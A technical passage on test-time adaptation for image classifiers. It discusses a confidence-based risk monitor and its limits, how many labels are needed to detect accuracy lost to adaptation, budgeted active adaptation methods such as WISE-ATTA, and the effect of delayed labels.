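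*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that calculates a lower bound on the adapted model's average error since the start of the stream. It raises an alarm when that bound exceeds an upper bound on the source model's error on clean images by more than a tolerance, usually 5 points. The monitor needs labelled clean images (1,000 in the paper) but no labels from the stream.

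The bound comes from flagging every prediction whose confidence is below a threshold. Some flagged predictions are correct, so the share of flags alone would overstate the error. The monitor assumes that flagged but correct predictions are no more common on the stream than on clean images, plus an allowance equal to the share of stream errors that escape flagging. Rearranging gives

$$\text{error on the stream} \;\ge\; \text{share flagged on the stream} \;-\; \text{share flagged but correct on clean images}$$

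apart from a constant factor that can be as close to 1 as one likes. If the monitor flags 45% of the stream and 10% of clean images are flagged but correct, the error is at least 35%. Wider margins then allow for sampling error, and in the experiments they kept the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below 20%, provided the images are independent and the assumption holds. Checking the assumption requires labels from the stream. Where Schirmer and colleagues checked, it held for adapted models apart from slight violations early in some streams.

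The monitor can detect a collapse even though it relies on the model's confidence. Schirmer and colleagues used a very high learning rate to make Tent collapse, and the monitor raised an alarm shortly after. This probably works because the monitor uses the labelled clean images to choose a new threshold after every update. A collapsed model misclassifies nearly all of those images too, so the best threshold flags almost everything.

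However, the monitor can't establish that adaptation reduced accuracy. That would also require an upper bound on the source model's error on the same corrupted images, which the monitor doesn't provide. On a stream of gradually increasing noise, Tent's error rose above the alarm level even though it made fewer errors than the source model. Switching adaptation off in response would have reduced accuracy. Conversely, Tent's 1.14-point loss on mild brightness in the 2026 grid would probably fall within the 5-point tolerance.

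Averaging from the start of the stream also delays the alarm. Suppose a model has an error of 20% for 1,000 batches and then misclassifies every image. If the alarm level is 30%, the average takes another 143 batches to reach it, even if every label is known.

### What a few labels buy

A small labelled sample allows a direct estimate of $\delta$, the accuracy lost to adaptation. The adapted model and a frozen copy of the source model classify the same randomly chosen images, and their answers are compared with the labels. For each image, let $D$ be 1 if only the source model is right, −1 if only the adapted model is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of $D$ is the estimate of $\delta$.

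If exactly one of the models is right on a share $s$ of images, the average of $D^2$ is $s$ and the variance of $D$ is $s-\delta^2$. The standard error on $n$ images is therefore $\sqrt{(s-\delta^2)/n}$. For the loss to equal two standard errors, the sample needs

$$n = \frac{4\,(s-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

images. With $s=0.20$ and a loss of 5 points, this is $4 \times 0.1975/0.0025 = 316$. With $s=0.05$ and a loss of 1 point, it is $4 \times 0.0499/0.0001 = 1{,}996$, or about 2,000.

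At these sizes, the measured loss would fall below two standard errors by chance about half the time. Detecting the loss about 84% of the time requires samples large enough that the true loss equals three standard errors, which raises the sizes to 711 and about 4,500.

Most of these images don't need a label, however, because $D$ is zero whenever both models predict the same class, whatever the correct answer is. A person only has to label the images on which the predictions differ. In the second example, that could be little more than 100 of the 2,000 images. The number grows if the models often make different mistakes on the same image, which could happen when the images are severely corrupted and there are 1,000 classes.

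Checking the two-standard-error rule after every new label would cause too many false alarms, which the betting game can also fix. Each time exactly one model is right, we bet a quarter of our money on the source model. If adaptation does no harm, the source model is right on at most half of these images, so the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. With a 5-point loss and $s=0.20$, the source model is right on 62.5% of them, and reaching 20 units takes roughly 475 labeled images in total.

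### Spending a label budget

A user who can obtain some labels could also train on them. Active test-time adaptation does this by asking for the correct labels of a few test images, but earlier methods usually ask for at least one in every batch. Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer (2026), in *WISE-ATTA*, set a budget for the whole stream, so their method also has to decide when to ask:

1. Count the images in the batch whose predictions have low entropy.
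2. Compare this count with those of recent batches, and ask for a label if it is high enough. With a budget of one label for every two batches, it has to be in roughly the top half.
3. Lower that bar if the method has used fewer labels than planned, and raise it if it has used more. This works without knowing the length of the stream.
4. In a chosen batch, ask for the label of the image whose prediction differs most from that of a slowly changing average of the model.
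5. Update the model with the ordinary training loss on that image and entropy minimisation on unlabelled ones.

Huzaifa and colleagues request labels during confident batches, arguing that a single correction is more useful when adaptation is otherwise going well. They use the last comparison to find an image whose prediction is still changing. On ImageNet-K, which has natural rather than synthetic changes, their method had an average error of 57.2% with at most half a label per batch. EATTA, an earlier method, had 58.0% with one label per batch, and SimATTA had 58.2% with three. The lead is small and the source model wasn't included, so these results show that timing can save labels but not that the method avoids regressions.

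Accuracy on the images labeled for training is a poor estimate of accuracy on the stream, because the method picks unusual images from unusually confident batches. With batches of 64, half a label per batch comes to 391 labels over 50,000 images. Labeling a random sample of that size would be enough to confirm the 5-point loss in the example above, so it may be worth reserving some of the labels for a random sample.

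Labels also take time to arrive. *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) accounts for this delay by requiring the model to predict before it receives a label, and by letting each label affect only images that arrive after the label does. The model's weights stay frozen, and a memory of labelled images corrects later predictions, so adaptation can't damage the network while labels are delayed. A method that updates weights can leave a damaged network running until the labels arrive. If a camera records ten images a second and labels take an hour, the model processes 36,000 images before the first label arrives. In batches of 64, that is about 560 updates, well past the roughly 200 at which ETA's accuracy peaked.
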